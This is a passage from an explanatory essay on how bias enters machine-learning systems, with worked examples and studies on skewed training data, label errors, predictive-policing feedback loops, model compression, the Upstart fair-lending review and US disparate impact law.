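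However, the share of Black men recognised as men fell from 92.5 to 73.5 percent. Averaged over the two sexes, the third classifier was no more accurate on Black faces than the first. The balanced data seem to have made the classifier label fewer Black faces male, which reduces errors for Black women but increases them for Black men. Each classifier also seems to have been tested on photographs from its own dataset, so some of the change may come from differences between the test photographs.

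Results from other experiments differ on how much the mix of faces in the training data matters. In *Frequency Matters* (2025), face-recognition models became much less accurate on an ethnic group when their training set left that group out. *Gone With the Bits* (2025) tested software that compresses pictures of faces. Training on African faces alone reduced the bias against them in one model but made no significant difference in the others.

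Gaps persist in recent systems, though they aren't inevitable. Tests with *FHIBE*, a benchmark for bias in image models, found that models tended to do better on younger and lighter-skinned people, though results varied by model and task. *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (2026) tested three gender classifiers on computer-generated faces. Two did worst on Black women, classifying as few as 32.5 percent correctly, while the third correctly classified at least 95.5 percent of women in every racial group.

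Besides producing false gaps by luck, a shortage of cases can hide real ones, as Ferrara warns.

### Labels that miss more of one group

If nobody records a false case, then

recorded rate = true rate × share of true cases recorded

In the hospital example, doctors diagnose only 60 percent of the ill patients in group B, so a true illness rate of 20 percent appears in the records as 12 percent. As in the hiring example, more records from the same source would not correct this error.

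Medical datasets often use a diagnosis as a stand-in for an illness. Suresh and Guttag point to racial and gender disparities in diagnosing conditions that involve pain, where the doctor has to judge what the patient reports. Arias-Duart and colleagues cite research in which women with pain got less effective relief, fewer opioids, and more antidepressants and mental health referrals than men. Forms can also leave out groups of people. In a hearing-loss study in the Spanish project, the standard list of occupations had no entry for homemakers. When the team added one, it covered 35 percent of the women and none of the men.

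Arrests can be a very poor proxy for offending. In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) compared drug arrests in Oakland, California, with estimates of drug use based on a national health survey and a simulated population that matched the city's demographics. Estimated drug use varied little across the city, but two largely non-white and low-income areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the areas outside them.

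People do not always use drugs where they live, so travel between neighbourhoods could explain part of the difference, but hardly a factor of 200. Lum replied to this objection in HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that most drug use happens indoors, and that about 65 percent of the recorded incidents were for possession, not dealing.

One reason police records are uneven may be where officers spend their time. *Smartphone Data Reveal Neighborhood-Level Racial Disparities in Police* (2025) used location data from police phones and found that officers spend more time in places with larger Black, Hispanic or Asian populations, both between and within cities.

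### Adding each fault on purpose

It is hard to tell from real records how much harm each fault does, because nobody has a clean version for comparison. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, avoided this problem by introducing faults into datasets on purpose. They either removed members of the disadvantaged group from the training data or changed some of that group's positive labels to negative. They did not alter the test data, and they repeated each experiment ten times.

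The table covers five of the eight comparisons. It shows the percentage-point gap between groups in the share of actual positive cases that the model found.

| What the model predicted, and for whom | Data as found | Disadvantaged group removed | 20% of its positive labels changed | All its positive labels changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High income, men and women | 8 | 21 | 21 | 55 |
| Disease on chest X-rays, men and women | 1 | 6 | 9 | 48 |
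| Skin conditions, light and dark skin | 9 | 11 | 16 | 28 |
| Employment, white people and others | 5 | 5 | 5 | 9 |
| No reoffending, white and Black defendants | 17 | 16 | 21 | 15 |

Changing a woman's X-ray label from disease to no disease simulates a missed diagnosis. Relabeling one in five of the women with disease this way raised the gap from 1 to 9 points. Removing all women from the training data raised it only to 6.

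Ceccon and colleagues conclude that the field has overemphasised under-representation. Their results are good evidence of this for the kinds of data they used, where the signs of the outcome may be similar enough in both groups that a model trained on one works for the other. But the face-recognition experiments show that a model trained on one group doesn't always work for another. The datasets may also have had faults before the researchers damaged them. People with dark skin made up only 14 percent of the undamaged skin dataset.

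The researchers also combined the faults. In six of the eight comparisons with 20 percent of the positive labels changed, leaving the disadvantaged group out of training gave a smaller gap than including it. The difference was clearly larger than the variation between runs in only one of those six, so this is weak evidence against collecting more data with bad labels.

Label errors usually did the most harm where the other inputs revealed who belonged to the group. A chest X-ray reveals a patient's sex almost perfectly, so a model can learn to miss disease in women while still finding it in men. In the employment data, where the inputs revealed race only weakly, the wrong labels lowered the model's success rate for both groups and barely widened the gap between them.

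### Accurate records of an unequal world

The Adult income dataset, in the first row of the table, is an example of historical bias. Among the people in it, 31 percent of the men and 11 percent of the women earned more than $50,000. Even if every entry is right, a lender that set credit limits using incomes predicted from this data would turn the pay gap into lower limits for women. Collecting more records would make the estimate of the gap more precise but would not remove it.

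No sampling method can fix this, because there is nothing wrong with the sample. Someone has to judge whether the prediction is a fair basis for the decision. Using the prediction to forecast tax revenue, for instance, would be much less troubling than using it to set credit limits.

Records alone often can't distinguish historical bias from label error. In the data that Ceccon and colleagues used, 39 percent of white defendants and 52 percent of Black defendants were recorded as reoffending. The two groups may have reoffended at different rates, or they may have reoffended at the same rate, with white reoffenders a quarter less likely to be caught than Black ones. Telling these explanations apart requires another source, such as the drug survey in Oakland.

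### Labels only for people someone selected

The invented bank has no labels for the people it turned away. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues note the same problem in hiring and parole in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2017). Employers see the performance only of people they hired, and nobody can observe whether a prisoner who stayed in prison would have reoffended.

Let *Y* be the outcome, *X* the recorded inputs, and *S* = 1 for people whom the earlier decision selected. The records show Pr(*Y* | *X*, *S* = 1), but the model should estimate Pr(*Y* | *X*). The two can differ when the earlier decision depended on something not included in *X*.

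Suppose 100 applicants from each group have the same income and debts, and 20 in each group would default. The bank lends to all 100 from group A, but only to the 40 from group B who impressed a loan officer in an interview. If four of those 40 default, the recorded default rate is 20 percent for group A and 10 percent for group B. A model trained on these records would recommend lending to people like the 60 whom the bank refused, of whom 16 would have defaulted. Here the error favours group B, but a loan officer who chose badly could make the group look riskier than it is. More years of lending under the same policy would not correct the error.

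The missing labels can far outnumber the ones an organisation has. In the tax data, the IRS had a label for roughly one return in 190. The resulting error is hard to measure without the missing labels, which is why the agency's random audits were so useful.

### How decisions create the next round of data

Selective labels create a feedback loop when an organisation uses its existing records to decide where to look next. Suppose two districts, North and South, have the same amount of crime, but the police have 60 crime records from North and 40 from South. Each day they send a patrol to one district, chosen with probability proportional to its number of records, and they record only the crime that the patrol sees.

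The next recorded crime will come from North with probability 0.6, which makes North's share 61/101. Otherwise it will come from South, and North's share will be 60/101. The expected share is therefore

0.6 × 61/101 + 0.4 × 60/101 = 0.6

The same happens with any starting numbers. If *n* of the *N* records come from North,

(*n*/*N*) × (*n* + 1)/(*N* + 1) + ((*N* − *n*)/*N*) × *n*/(*N* + 1) = *n*/*N*

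The patrol finds crime equally often in both districts, yet on average the records never move towards equality.

In any one city, the share will fluctuate before it settles. Ensign and colleagues, who model policing in this way, show that the final share is a random draw from a beta distribution set by the starting counts. With 60 and 40 records, the final share has a mean of 60 percent and a standard deviation of about 5 points, so North gets more than half of the patrols about 98 times in 100. With six and four records, the standard deviation is 15 points, and chance in the first few weeks matters much more.

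If the two districts' crime rates differ at all, the feedback loop eventually sends every patrol to the district with the higher rate. This happens even when patrols find crime on 10 percent of visits to one district and 11 percent of visits to the other.

Crimes that residents report weaken the loop, because the reports arrive whether or not a patrol is there. If crime and reporting are equal in North and South, adding reported crime to the records brings the shares back to 50–50. If crime is unequal, the shares settle at the wrong values, though sometimes close to the right ones. Ensign and colleagues studied two Oakland districts where estimated drug use justified sending 57 percent of patrols to the first. That district ended up with all the patrols when only discovered crime counted, but their formula gives it about 60 percent when discovered and reported crime are weighted equally.

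Lum and Isaac had already shown a feedback loop in an algorithm published by PredPol, then one of the largest vendors of crime-prediction software. The algorithm was based on earthquake models. Each recorded crime temporarily raises the predicted crime rate nearby, much as an earthquake raises the chance of aftershocks. Lum and Isaac applied the algorithm to Oakland's drug crime records and found that it would have led police to target Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was roughly equal. They then assumed that police would find 20 percent more crime wherever the algorithm sent them. As these extra crimes entered the data, the algorithm predicted a growing share of the city's crime in the places it had already targeted.

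### Objections and evidence from real patrols

PredPol objected that it did not predict drug crime. The company's explanation, quoted in Mic's *Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*, was that police can enforce drug laws selectively. Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, two of whom are founders of PredPol, add in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* that most predictive policing systems rely on crimes reported by the public, such as burglary, and not on arrests.

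Lum answered that she and Isaac had chosen drug crimes because they could use an independent survey for comparison, and that their data included incidents without an arrest. Reporting can also be uneven. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation of Bogotá by Akpinar and colleagues that used only victims' reports. The models predicted fewer hotspots in districts where victims reported less, whatever the true crime rate. So leaving out drug arrests removes one source of error, but the police still need to know how reporting varies.

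Brantingham and colleagues analysed a randomised trial in three Los Angeles police divisions between 2011 and 2013. Each day, officers received a map of 20 small target areas chosen by either an algorithm or a human analyst, with the source assigned at random. The racial mix of arrests did not differ significantly between the two. Arrests roughly doubled inside the algorithm's areas, but more crime also occurred there, so arrests per crime were about the same or lower.

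The trial is fair evidence that the algorithm was no worse than the analysts over those months. It doesn't rule out a feedback loop, because the analysts may have sent officers to the same heavily recorded places. The two methods also alternated within each division, so records created under one could influence the other.

Jabri (2023), in *Algorithmic Policing*, tested whether patrols change the records. In November 2019, a large US police force added two kinds of burglary to the crimes that PredPol used, which changed the areas on officers' maps. The software kept calculating the old areas in the background, so Jabri could compare areas officers were told to patrol with similar areas they were not. Patrols cut serious property and violent crime by about 3 incidents per 1,000 areas, from an average of 9.3. Reports of shots fired rose by slightly more than 0.5 per 1,000, against an average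 of 0.49. Traffic incidents also seem to have risen, but the evidence is weaker.

The type of crime therefore determines whether the loop strengthens or corrects itself. If a patrol deters burglary, fewer burglaries enter the records and the software will tend to send the next patrol elsewhere. Lum and Isaac's assumption of 20 percent more crime fits offences that police have to be present to notice. Shots fired were one of the software's inputs in Jabri's city, so a system that doesn't use drug arrest data can still have an input that rises with patrols.

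Jabri also found racial differences in who was arrested. Patrols reduced arrests of white people for serious violent crime, but there was no similar fall for Black people. Weaker evidence suggests that patrols increased traffic arrests of Black people. A comparison of patrols directed by the algorithm with patrols directed by human analysts, as in Los Angeles, could miss effects like these if both produced them.

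Other evidence covers more places but is less informative about causes. The Markup's *The Disparate Impact of Predictive Policing Software* (2021) analysed 5.9 million real PredPol predictions and found persistent differences in race and income between the neighbourhoods the software targeted and those it did not. This finding doesn't establish how much of the difference in targeting corresponded to actual differences in crime.

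Semsar and colleagues simulated 300 days of policing in Baltimore and compared predictive software with hot-spot policing, the older practice of sending officers to places with many past crimes. Both developed feedback loops. The software was fairer and more accurate at first, but its bias grew faster. In some runs it sent too many officers to white neighbourhoods, so bias elsewhere may not run in the same direction as in Oakland.

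### Random sampling and its price

A police force could break the loop by choosing where to patrol at random. If a coin toss sent the patrol to North or South each day, the new records would approach a 50–50 split. But where crime rates differ, random patrols would spend as much time in quiet districts as in busy ones. The force could randomise only one patrol in ten, but then it would learn slowly. If patrols found crime on 10 percent of visits to one district and 11 percent of visits to another, the force would need about 7,500 random visits to each to detect the difference.

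To get its labels, the bank in the invented example lent to 450 flagged applicants in a trial, and 180 of them defaulted. Random tax audits have a downside too, because people are investigated when nothing in their returns gave a reason for it.

Ensign and colleagues propose a simpler correction that filters the records and leaves the patrols and the software unchanged. The filter drops a larger share of discovered crimes from districts that police visit more often. With patrols split 60–40 between North and South, it would keep a record from North with probability 0.4 and one from South with probability 0.6. The two districts would then add records at the same rate (0.6 × 0.4 = 0.4 × 0.6), and their shares would move towards equality, but the filter would discard 52 percent of the new records. Weighting records less where patrols are more frequent would keep them all, but the few records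 from rarely visited districts would then count heavily and make the estimates unstable. When the researchers applied the filter to a simulation of PredPol, its predictions fluctuated noisily around the correct split between districts.

Both remedies depend on patrols recording crime equally well wherever they go. If officers stop people in North for things they overlook in South, random visits will reproduce the difference, and so will the filtered records. Correcting that requires a second measurement that doesn't depend on the same officers. For medical labels, Arias-Duart and colleagues recommend having more than one professional label the clinical data. This takes more of clinicians' time and will not help if they all miss the same patients.

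## Choosing and training the model

A model can create a disparity even when the team has chosen a good target and every record is accurate. Suppose a bank has accurate records of its past borrowers, 90 percent of whom belong to group A and 10 percent to group B. In both groups, a borrower with no recent late payments has a 5 percent chance of default. Each late payment adds 10 percentage points to that risk in group A but only 2 in group B, perhaps because many people in group B have irregular pay and catch up quickly.

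The bank fits one rule to everybody: risk = 5 + *s* × (number of late payments). Training looks for the value of *s* with the smallest average loss, where loss measures how far the predictions are from the outcomes. For any set of groups *g*, the average loss is

*L* = Σ *w*<sub>g</sub> *L*<sub>g</sub>

where *w*<sub>g</sub> is the group's share of the records and *L*<sub>g</sub> its own average loss. If the bank uses squared error, and late payments are equally common in both groups, the part of the loss that depends on *s* is proportional to

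0.9(*s* − 10)² + 0.1(*s* − 2)²

This is smallest at *s* = 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 2 = 9.2. The rule understates the risk per late payment by 0.8 percentage points for group A and overstates it by 7.2 for group B. Anyone with three late payments gets a predicted risk of 32.6 percent, which is above the bank's threshold of 25 percent, so the bank refuses them all. Their true risk is 35 percent in group A and 11 percent in group B.

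Collecting ten times as many records in the same proportions would leave *s* at 9.2. Giving the groups equal weight would lower it to 6, and the bank would then accept everyone with three late payments, including the risky borrowers in group A. No single value of *s* suits both groups, a problem Suresh and Guttag call aggregation bias. An input that captures the reason for the difference, such as how regularly someone's pay arrives, might solve it. A separate model for each race would also fit both groups, but in US lending it could amount to disparate treatment.

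When group A is much larger than group B, a team that compares finished models only by average error rate can choose one that is slightly better for group A and much worse for group B, because the larger group counts for more in the average.

### Many weak inputs

Training can also make predictions more lopsided than the records. *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification* (Leino, Black and colleagues, 2018) measures this as the share of cases for which a model predicts an outcome, minus the share that have it. It cites an image dataset in which the person cooking was twice as likely to be a woman as a man. A model trained on it predicted women five times as often as men.

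Some of this exaggeration is needed to maximize accuracy. If the inputs reveal little about individuals, the best yes-or-no guess for almost everyone is the more common outcome. Leino and colleagues give a formula for this effect in one simple kind of data. In such data, if 75 percent of people have an outcome and the inputs separate the two classes by only half a standard deviation, the most accurate possible model predicts the outcome for about 99 percent of people.

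The rest is avoidable. The researchers generated data in which exactly half the cases had the outcome. One strong input pointed towards each class, but all 1,000 weak inputs pointed towards the same class. They trained the model by stochastic gradient descent, a common method that adjusts the weights in many small steps. With too little data, the model gave the weak inputs too much weight and over-predicted the class they pointed towards by 24 percentage points.

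Small excesses in a model's weights add up. If each of 75 weak signs of default gets 0.02 too much weight on the log-odds scale, the excess totals 1.5 for an applicant who shows all of them. Unless something else in the model offsets it, that raises the applicant's estimated risk from 50 percent to 82 percent.

Leino and colleagues' most successful remedy was to keep only the most influential inputs. On a prostate dataset, this cut the over-prediction from 47 to 10 points and raised accuracy from 53 to 90 percent, but on a colon dataset it hardly helped. Training with some alternatives to stochastic gradient descent also produced much less over-prediction.

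These experiments measured skew between outcomes, not between protected groups. The mechanism would create a group disparity if the signs of default that the model overweights were more common in one group. This is plausible for a lender with hundreds of inputs, but it remains an inference.

### Making a model smaller

Companies often compress a trained model so that it needs less computing power or fits on a phone. Pruning removes some of its weights or layers, while quantisation stores the weights less precisely. *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models* (Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues, 2020) examines compressed versions of software that detects blond hair in photographs of celebrities. Blond women made up 14 percent of the training photographs and blond men 0.85 percent. Removing 95 percent of the weights lowered overall accuracy only from 94.7 to 93.4 percent, but raised the false positive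 rate by 49.5 percent for men and 6.3 percent for women.

Those increases are relative to very different starting points. Converting them into rates gives a less tidy picture.

| Error | Before pruning | After pruning |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled other men blond | 0.9% | 1.4% |
| Labelled other women blond | 4.1% | 4.4% |
| Missed blond men | 62.7% | 67.9% |
| Missed blond women | 19.1% | 26.8% |

The experiment shows that a small change in overall accuracy can hide larger changes for some people. It is weaker evidence that the rarest group always loses most, because the number of missed cases rose more for women than for men, although blond men were the rarest group.

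Hooker and colleagues also propose a way to look for harm without data on race or sex. They trained 30 models at each level of compression and listed the photographs for which the models' most common label changed with compression. Rare kinds of photograph were over-represented on the list. A lender that keeps race data away from its modellers could make a similar list of applicants and have someone examine it.

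Later work suggests that the damage depends on the degree of compression and the type of model. In *Bias in Pruned Vision Models* (2023), bias on some protected attributes clearly grew when pruning removed 95 percent or more of the weights.

In *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness*, Kolluri, Kampouridis and Shekhar (2026) pruned a speech-to-text system. Removing two of the 32 layers in its audio component lowered the overall word error rate from 21.6 to 21.1 percent. For Black speakers the rate rose from 27.2 to 28.1 percent, and they were the only group with a statistically significant increase. A company that checked only the overall rate would have approved the smaller model.

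With eight layers removed, the error rate reached 51 percent for Black speakers and 26.5 percent for Asian speakers, and the gap between them grew from 13.5 to 24.5 points. But both rates nearly doubled, and the ratio between them fell slightly, from 1.99 to 1.92. The error rate rose by about half for white speakers, from 20.6 to 31.7 percent, but more than doubled for Native Hawaiian speakers, who had started with the lowest rate. Gaps between accents in other recordings didn't clearly widen. Kolluri and colleagues trained each version only once, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

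Results for language models are also mixed. *How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models* (Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues, 2025) found that quantisation slightly increased stereotyping and unfairness in generated text, mostly under aggressive compression, but could reduce toxic language. *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias* (2026) cites tests of 50 quantised models in which average bias scores changed by less than 2 percent, while differences between demographic groups reached 18.6 percent.

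Wu, Semenova and colleagues (2026), in *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression*, compared 11 compression methods and likewise found that averages stayed stable while results for different groups shifted in opposite directions. In tests of factual knowledge, the compressed models lost a larger share of their original accuracy on well-known facts than on obscure ones, though the pattern varied between models and methods. This is further evidence against a general rule that compression harms rare cases most.

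Privacy protection can have a similar effect. One technique, differential privacy, adds random noise so that nobody can tell from the result whether a particular person's record was in the data. Noise that shifts a count by ten changes the count for a group of 1,000 by 1 percent and for a group of 50 by 20 percent. Angelozzi and Arcolezi (2026), in *Where to Intervene?*, trained models on artificial records generated from four datasets with differential privacy. The noise could reduce both accuracy and fairness, and standard fairness corrections only partly reversed the loss of fairness.

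### Equally accurate models that reject different people

A team can usually choose among several good models. Suppose the bank has 500 applicants from each group. In each group, 350 are clearly good risks, 100 are clearly bad and 50 are borderline, with an even chance of repaying. One model approves all the borderline applicants from group A and none from group B, so its approval rates are 80 and 70 percent. Another approves 25 borderline applicants from each group, so both rates are 75 percent. The two models are equally accurate because each will, on average, misjudge 50 of the 100 borderline applicants.

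Models trained on the same records can be equally accurate but differ in their disparities, because training involves chance. The program may start from random weights, read the records in a random order or use a random subset of them. Researchers call the result model multiplicity. It matters legally because a disparate impact case can depend on whether a less discriminatory alternative exists. If retraining produces an equally accurate model with a smaller disparity, the firm can't easily argue that its business needed the larger one. Since the firm controls the training, it can look for such a model with far less effort than a rejected applicant can.

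### The Upstart review

Upstart's platform uses machine learning to approve and price personal loans for banks and investors. Its inputs include borrowers' education. In February 2020 an advocacy group, the Student Borrower Protection Center, argued that using this information raised prices for people who had attended historically Black colleges and similar institutions. Upstart disputed this. That December, the company, the advocacy group and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund agreed to have the civil rights law firm Relman Colfax test the model. The CFPB, the federal consumer finance regulator, also required Upstart to research less discriminatory models.

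Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022) describes a search for alternative models. The monitor's method required the search because the approval rate for Black applicants was less than 90 percent of the rate for white applicants. The monitor's team tried many combinations of Upstart's inputs and adjusted the settings that control training. It then measured each new model's errors and disparities, and two candidates stood out.

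| Change from Upstart's model | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Error, on Upstart's own scale | 4.8 points worse | 15.3 points worse |
| Approval ratios | Better for Black and Hispanic applicants | At least 0.90 for every group tested |
| Loans accepted | 3.7% more | 10.5% more |
| Expected profit for lenders and investors | About 3.6% less | About 12.2% less |

The figures in the last two rows are calculated as if Upstart's existing model predicted repayment perfectly, which it does not. They may therefore overstate the lost profit, because they leave out any profit from applicants whom that model wrongly refused.

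Relman Colfax, the monitor, judged Model 2 good enough because the average error of Upstart's model had a standard error of 10 points. It reasoned that Upstart had already accepted that much uncertainty by using its model, so an alternative within 10 points would meet the same business need. Upstart preferred to test both models on the same loans and measure the difference directly.

Suppose the existing model has errors of 90, 100 and 110 on three sets of loans, and the alternative has errors of 95, 105 and 115. The alternative's average error, 105, is within the existing model's range, but its error is higher on every set. Upstart's comparison is better at detecting a real loss of accuracy like this one, but it can't determine whether a five-point increase in error matters to a lender, which was the monitor's concern.

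The monitor had some evidence that such losses shrink over time. It trained a simplified version of Upstart's model and a less discriminatory alternative on older loans. The alternative was 8.9 points worse on other loans from the same years but only 0.4 points worse on loans from early 2019. However, the team had used later loans, including those from early 2019, to choose which inputs to drop, so this was not an independent test.

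If the tolerance is set by the size of the uncertainty, a lender with less test data has to accept a larger loss. The monitor estimated that using 15 test samples instead of five would have cut the acceptable loss from 10 points to about 5, and Model 2 would barely have passed. It seems better to base the tolerance on what the loss would cost, or on the loss the lender tolerates elsewhere. Some lenders, for instance, keep using a model until a standard measure of its accuracy has fallen by 5 percent.

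Upstart replaced its model before the analysis was complete, so the monitor never formally recommended Model 2 and instead asked Upstart to apply the method to future versions. Upstart had accepted nearly everything else, but it maintained that the monitor's approach would "unacceptably compromise the accuracy of its models". Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024) ended the review with this dispute unresolved. Upstart planned to use its own technique, in which a second model detects disparities and helps to reduce them, mainly when an approval ratio fell below 0.80. The monitor did not check the technique's results.

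The strongest argument from the monitor, Relman Colfax, is that a lender that tolerates no loss of accuracy would "rarely if ever" adopt an alternative model, however elaborate its search. The lender has already tuned its existing model for one measure of accuracy, so most alternatives will score a little worse on that measure.

In their 2023 survey of the pipeline, Black and colleagues criticise the review for searching blindly at a single stage. They argue that it might have found a better model sooner with tools for locating the source of the disparity. Nobody has tested this on Upstart's system, but the search left the target and the data on past loans unchanged, and either can produce disparities that no choice of inputs will remove.

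### When a search can stop

Lenders object that a search could go on forever, since the next model might always be better. Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, answer with a stopping rule. Let *c* be the cost of training one more model and *b* the value of reducing the disparity by one percentage point. The firm stops when

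expected reduction from one more model ≤ *c*/*b*

Suppose a firm trains several models to find a less discriminatory one. If training another model costs $1,000 and each one-point reduction in disparity is worth $10,000, the firm stops when it expects the next model to reduce disparity by less than 0.1 points. The firm can't know the expected reduction exactly, so it calculates an upper limit that holds with high probability. It could show this calculation to a court as evidence that its search was reasonable.

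In tests on public credit and housing data, the gains shrank to hundredths of a percent per model after about 60 models, and in several cases after fewer than ten. This makes cost a weak reason for refusing to search, at least where training is cheap. But the guarantee covers only repeated runs of one training procedure. Hays and colleagues suggest that a firm whose search has stalled could work on other parts of the pipeline.

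Testing many models and choosing the one with the smallest gap in approval rates also tends to make the gap look smaller than it is. Suppose 60 models all have a true gap of 15 points, and the bank tests each on a different sample of 1,000 people per group. By luck alone, the best one would appear to have a gap of about 11 points, and the apparent improvement would disappear with new applicants. Critics call it "D-hacking" when a firm deliberately reports a reduction that holds only on the data it used to find it.

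*What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, 2024) gives the extreme example of a lending rule that approves everyone in the old data who repaid and everyone who has applied since. The rule is perfectly accurate on the old data and has no disparity on the new, but no bank could use it. A plaintiff can nearly always build a model that performs better than the firm's on existing data, and a court has no fresh data on which to compare them. Laufer and colleagues conclude that courts need a standard of reasonableness, under which they would consider, for example, whether the plaintiff's model is much more complicated than the firm's.

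They also work out which combinations of accuracy and disparity are possible. In the bank's trial, 90 percent of group A and 80 percent of group B repaid. A perfect model would approve exactly those people, leaving a 10-point gap in approval rates. Closing that gap would take at least 100 wrong decisions among the 2,000 applicants, so no model with equal approval rates could be more than 95 percent accurate. The bank's own model was only 80.5 percent accurate, well below the level at which this limit would apply.

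Finding the best available model is harder than proving that it exists. Laufer and colleagues prove that the general problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large case in a practical amount of time. But a firm only needs to improve on the model it has. In their experiments, randomly generating alternative models sometimes reduced the disparity on new data without reducing accuracy.

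### Disparate impact law in late 2026

When the Upstart review began, federal policy favoured such searches, though the standard was vague. Under the official commentary on the lending regulation, the test was whether a business need could "reasonably be achieved as well" by means with less disparate impact. Some courts required an "equally effective" alternative, while others used looser wording. Hays and colleagues note that the US housing department stressed in 2020 that firms need not accept "materially greater costs", but said in 2023 that some extra cost would not rule out an alternative.

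Federal agencies now put much less pressure on firms to search for less discriminatory models. In April 2025, President Trump signed an executive order telling agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate impact rules, and the CFPB has removed the doctrine from its lending regulation. But Congress wrote disparate impact into employment law in 1991, and the Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act covers it, so workers and tenants can still bring claims. Borrowers are in a weaker position because, without the regulation's support, they must persuade a court that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act itself allows such claims.

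Some states have moved in the opposite direction. New Jersey adopted detailed disparate impact rules in December 2025 that cover automated decisions in employment, housing and lending. Since January 2026, Illinois has barred employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating against a protected group. In July 2025, the student lender Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle claims by the Massachusetts attorney general, who alleged, among other things, that its use of average default rates at applicants' colleges had disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants.

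## What the system perceives about each person

A model in use can work only with the information it receives. An applicant fills in a form, uploads a résumé or answers questions by phone, and software turns this material into inputs. This stage can put a group at a disadvantage in three ways, even when the target is good, the records are accurate and the training was careful. An input can reveal a protected trait, as the name of a women's college does. An input can be less informative for one group than for another. Or the system can misread people from one group, for example by transcribing their speech less accurately.

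Suppose an employer wants people who would score at least 70 on a measure of job performance, and its model receives only the name of each applicant's high school. Half the applicants from school A would score 90 and half would score 60, so the model predicts 75 for all of them. Half the applicants from school B would score 80 and half would score 40, so the model predicts 60. The employer interviews everyone from school A and rejects everyone from school B, including the half who would score 80. This happens even though every input is correct and the predictions are right on average for each school.

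In the United States, the high school a person attended correlates with race, so a hiring rule based on it could turn away many more applicants from one racial group. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that an employer that also collected each applicant's grades could identify people who did well at a poorly funded school. In this case, the remedy is to collect more information about each person, although employers and lenders worried about discrimination usually delete some.

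### Deleting race or sex

Deleting a trait from a model's inputs does little to prevent discrimination if other inputs reveal it. Fagan (2025), in *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions*, imagines a bank whose divorced customers default more often. US law forbids the bank to refuse loans because of marital status, so its model uses two other inputs that together predict default perfectly: whether an applicant has changed her last name, and how many joint bank accounts she has. When a statistician adds marital status to the model, the predictive power of both inputs falls to zero, because they had predicted default only by revealing who was divorced.

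Real inputs are rarely such pure proxies. A neighbourhood may reveal something about both race and property values. Fagan therefore proposes that when two models predict equally well, the bank should use the one whose inputs have less total power as proxies for protected traits. If the model with less proxy power is slightly less accurate, lawmakers could cap proxy power. Measuring proxy power requires data on the protected trait, which modellers often lack.

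Deleting the trait can also prevent a model from correcting a biased input. Suppose a college uses reference letters to predict students' performance. The letters are accurate for group A but understate group B's performance by 10 points, and both groups are equally common at every letter score. This is what happens to two students whose letters both score 80:

| | True performance | Prediction without group | Error |
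|---|---|---|---|
| Student from group A | 80 | 85 | 5 points too high |
| Student from group B | 90 | 85 | 5 points too low |

For any letter score *L*, the model without group membership predicts the average performance of everyone with that score:

0.5 × *L* + 0.5 × (*L* + 10) = *L* + 5

If group B makes up a share *q* of the students at each score, the prediction is *L* + 10*q*. The model underrates group B by 10(1 − *q*) points and overrates group A by 10*q*. If group B is a tenth of the students at each score, the model underrates it by 9 points and overrates group A by 1. A model that used group membership would predict *L* for group A and *L* + 10 for group B, with no error for either.

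### Letting a model use the trait

Kleinberg and colleagues argue that the law should sometimes allow a model to use characteristics such as sex. In one of their examples, managers rate salesmen fairly but give every saleswoman the lowest possible rating, so the ratings help to predict men's sales but not women's. A model without data on each person's sex has to treat a low rating the same way for everyone. With that information and enough data, it would learn to use the ratings only for men.

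They also simulated college admissions with data on 4,274 white and 469 Black students from a national survey that began in 1988. They fixed the share of admitted students with a grade average below 2.75 at 14 percent. Black students made up 7 percent of those admitted under a model that ignored race and 19 percent under one that used it. A third version, which adjusted the high-school data so that both groups had the same averages, gave 11 percent. The model that ignored race ranked some Black students among the most likely to get low grades, while the model that used race correctly ranked them among the least likely.

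In their simulation, Kleinberg and colleagues ranked Black and white applicants separately and chose how many to admit from each list, so race affected admission directly as well as through the scores. The simulation therefore does not isolate the benefit of better predictions.

The argument also depends on whether the target is biased. If the letters are fair but the grades used as labels understate group B's performance by 10 points, a model that doesn't know each person's group underrates everyone by 5 points, while a model that does learns the graders' bias exactly and underrates group B by 10. If both the letters and the grades understate group B's performance by 10 points, knowing the group makes no difference, because the two biases match and the model has nothing to correct.

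The legal objection is that two applicants with identical letters would get different scores because of race, which looks like disparate treatment. When Kleinberg and colleagues wrote in 2019, the Supreme Court still allowed colleges to consider race to promote diversity. In 2023 it ruled against Harvard's race-based admissions programme, though it let universities consider how race had affected an applicant's life. The Court added that "what cannot be done directly cannot be done indirectly", so a college cannot simply switch to a proxy for race.

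Legal scholars disagree about corrections for biased data. Fagan cites Pauline Kim, who argues that some corrections don't count as discrimination, and Jason Bent, who suggests that race-aware corrections need the same justification as affirmative action.

The 10-point correction also faces a moral objection. It is right for group B on average, but some students in group B had fair teachers, and some in group A had unfair ones. The model would raise the scores of the former but not the latter, because of their group. Kleinberg and colleagues could answer that the blind model also makes an assumption about groups, since it assumes that a letter means the same thing for everybody. This answer seems strong where someone has shown that the letters are biased. It doesn't justify using the trait in general, because the same access would let a model mark women down for leaving jobs sooner.

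### Sensitive inputs in AI-written pipelines

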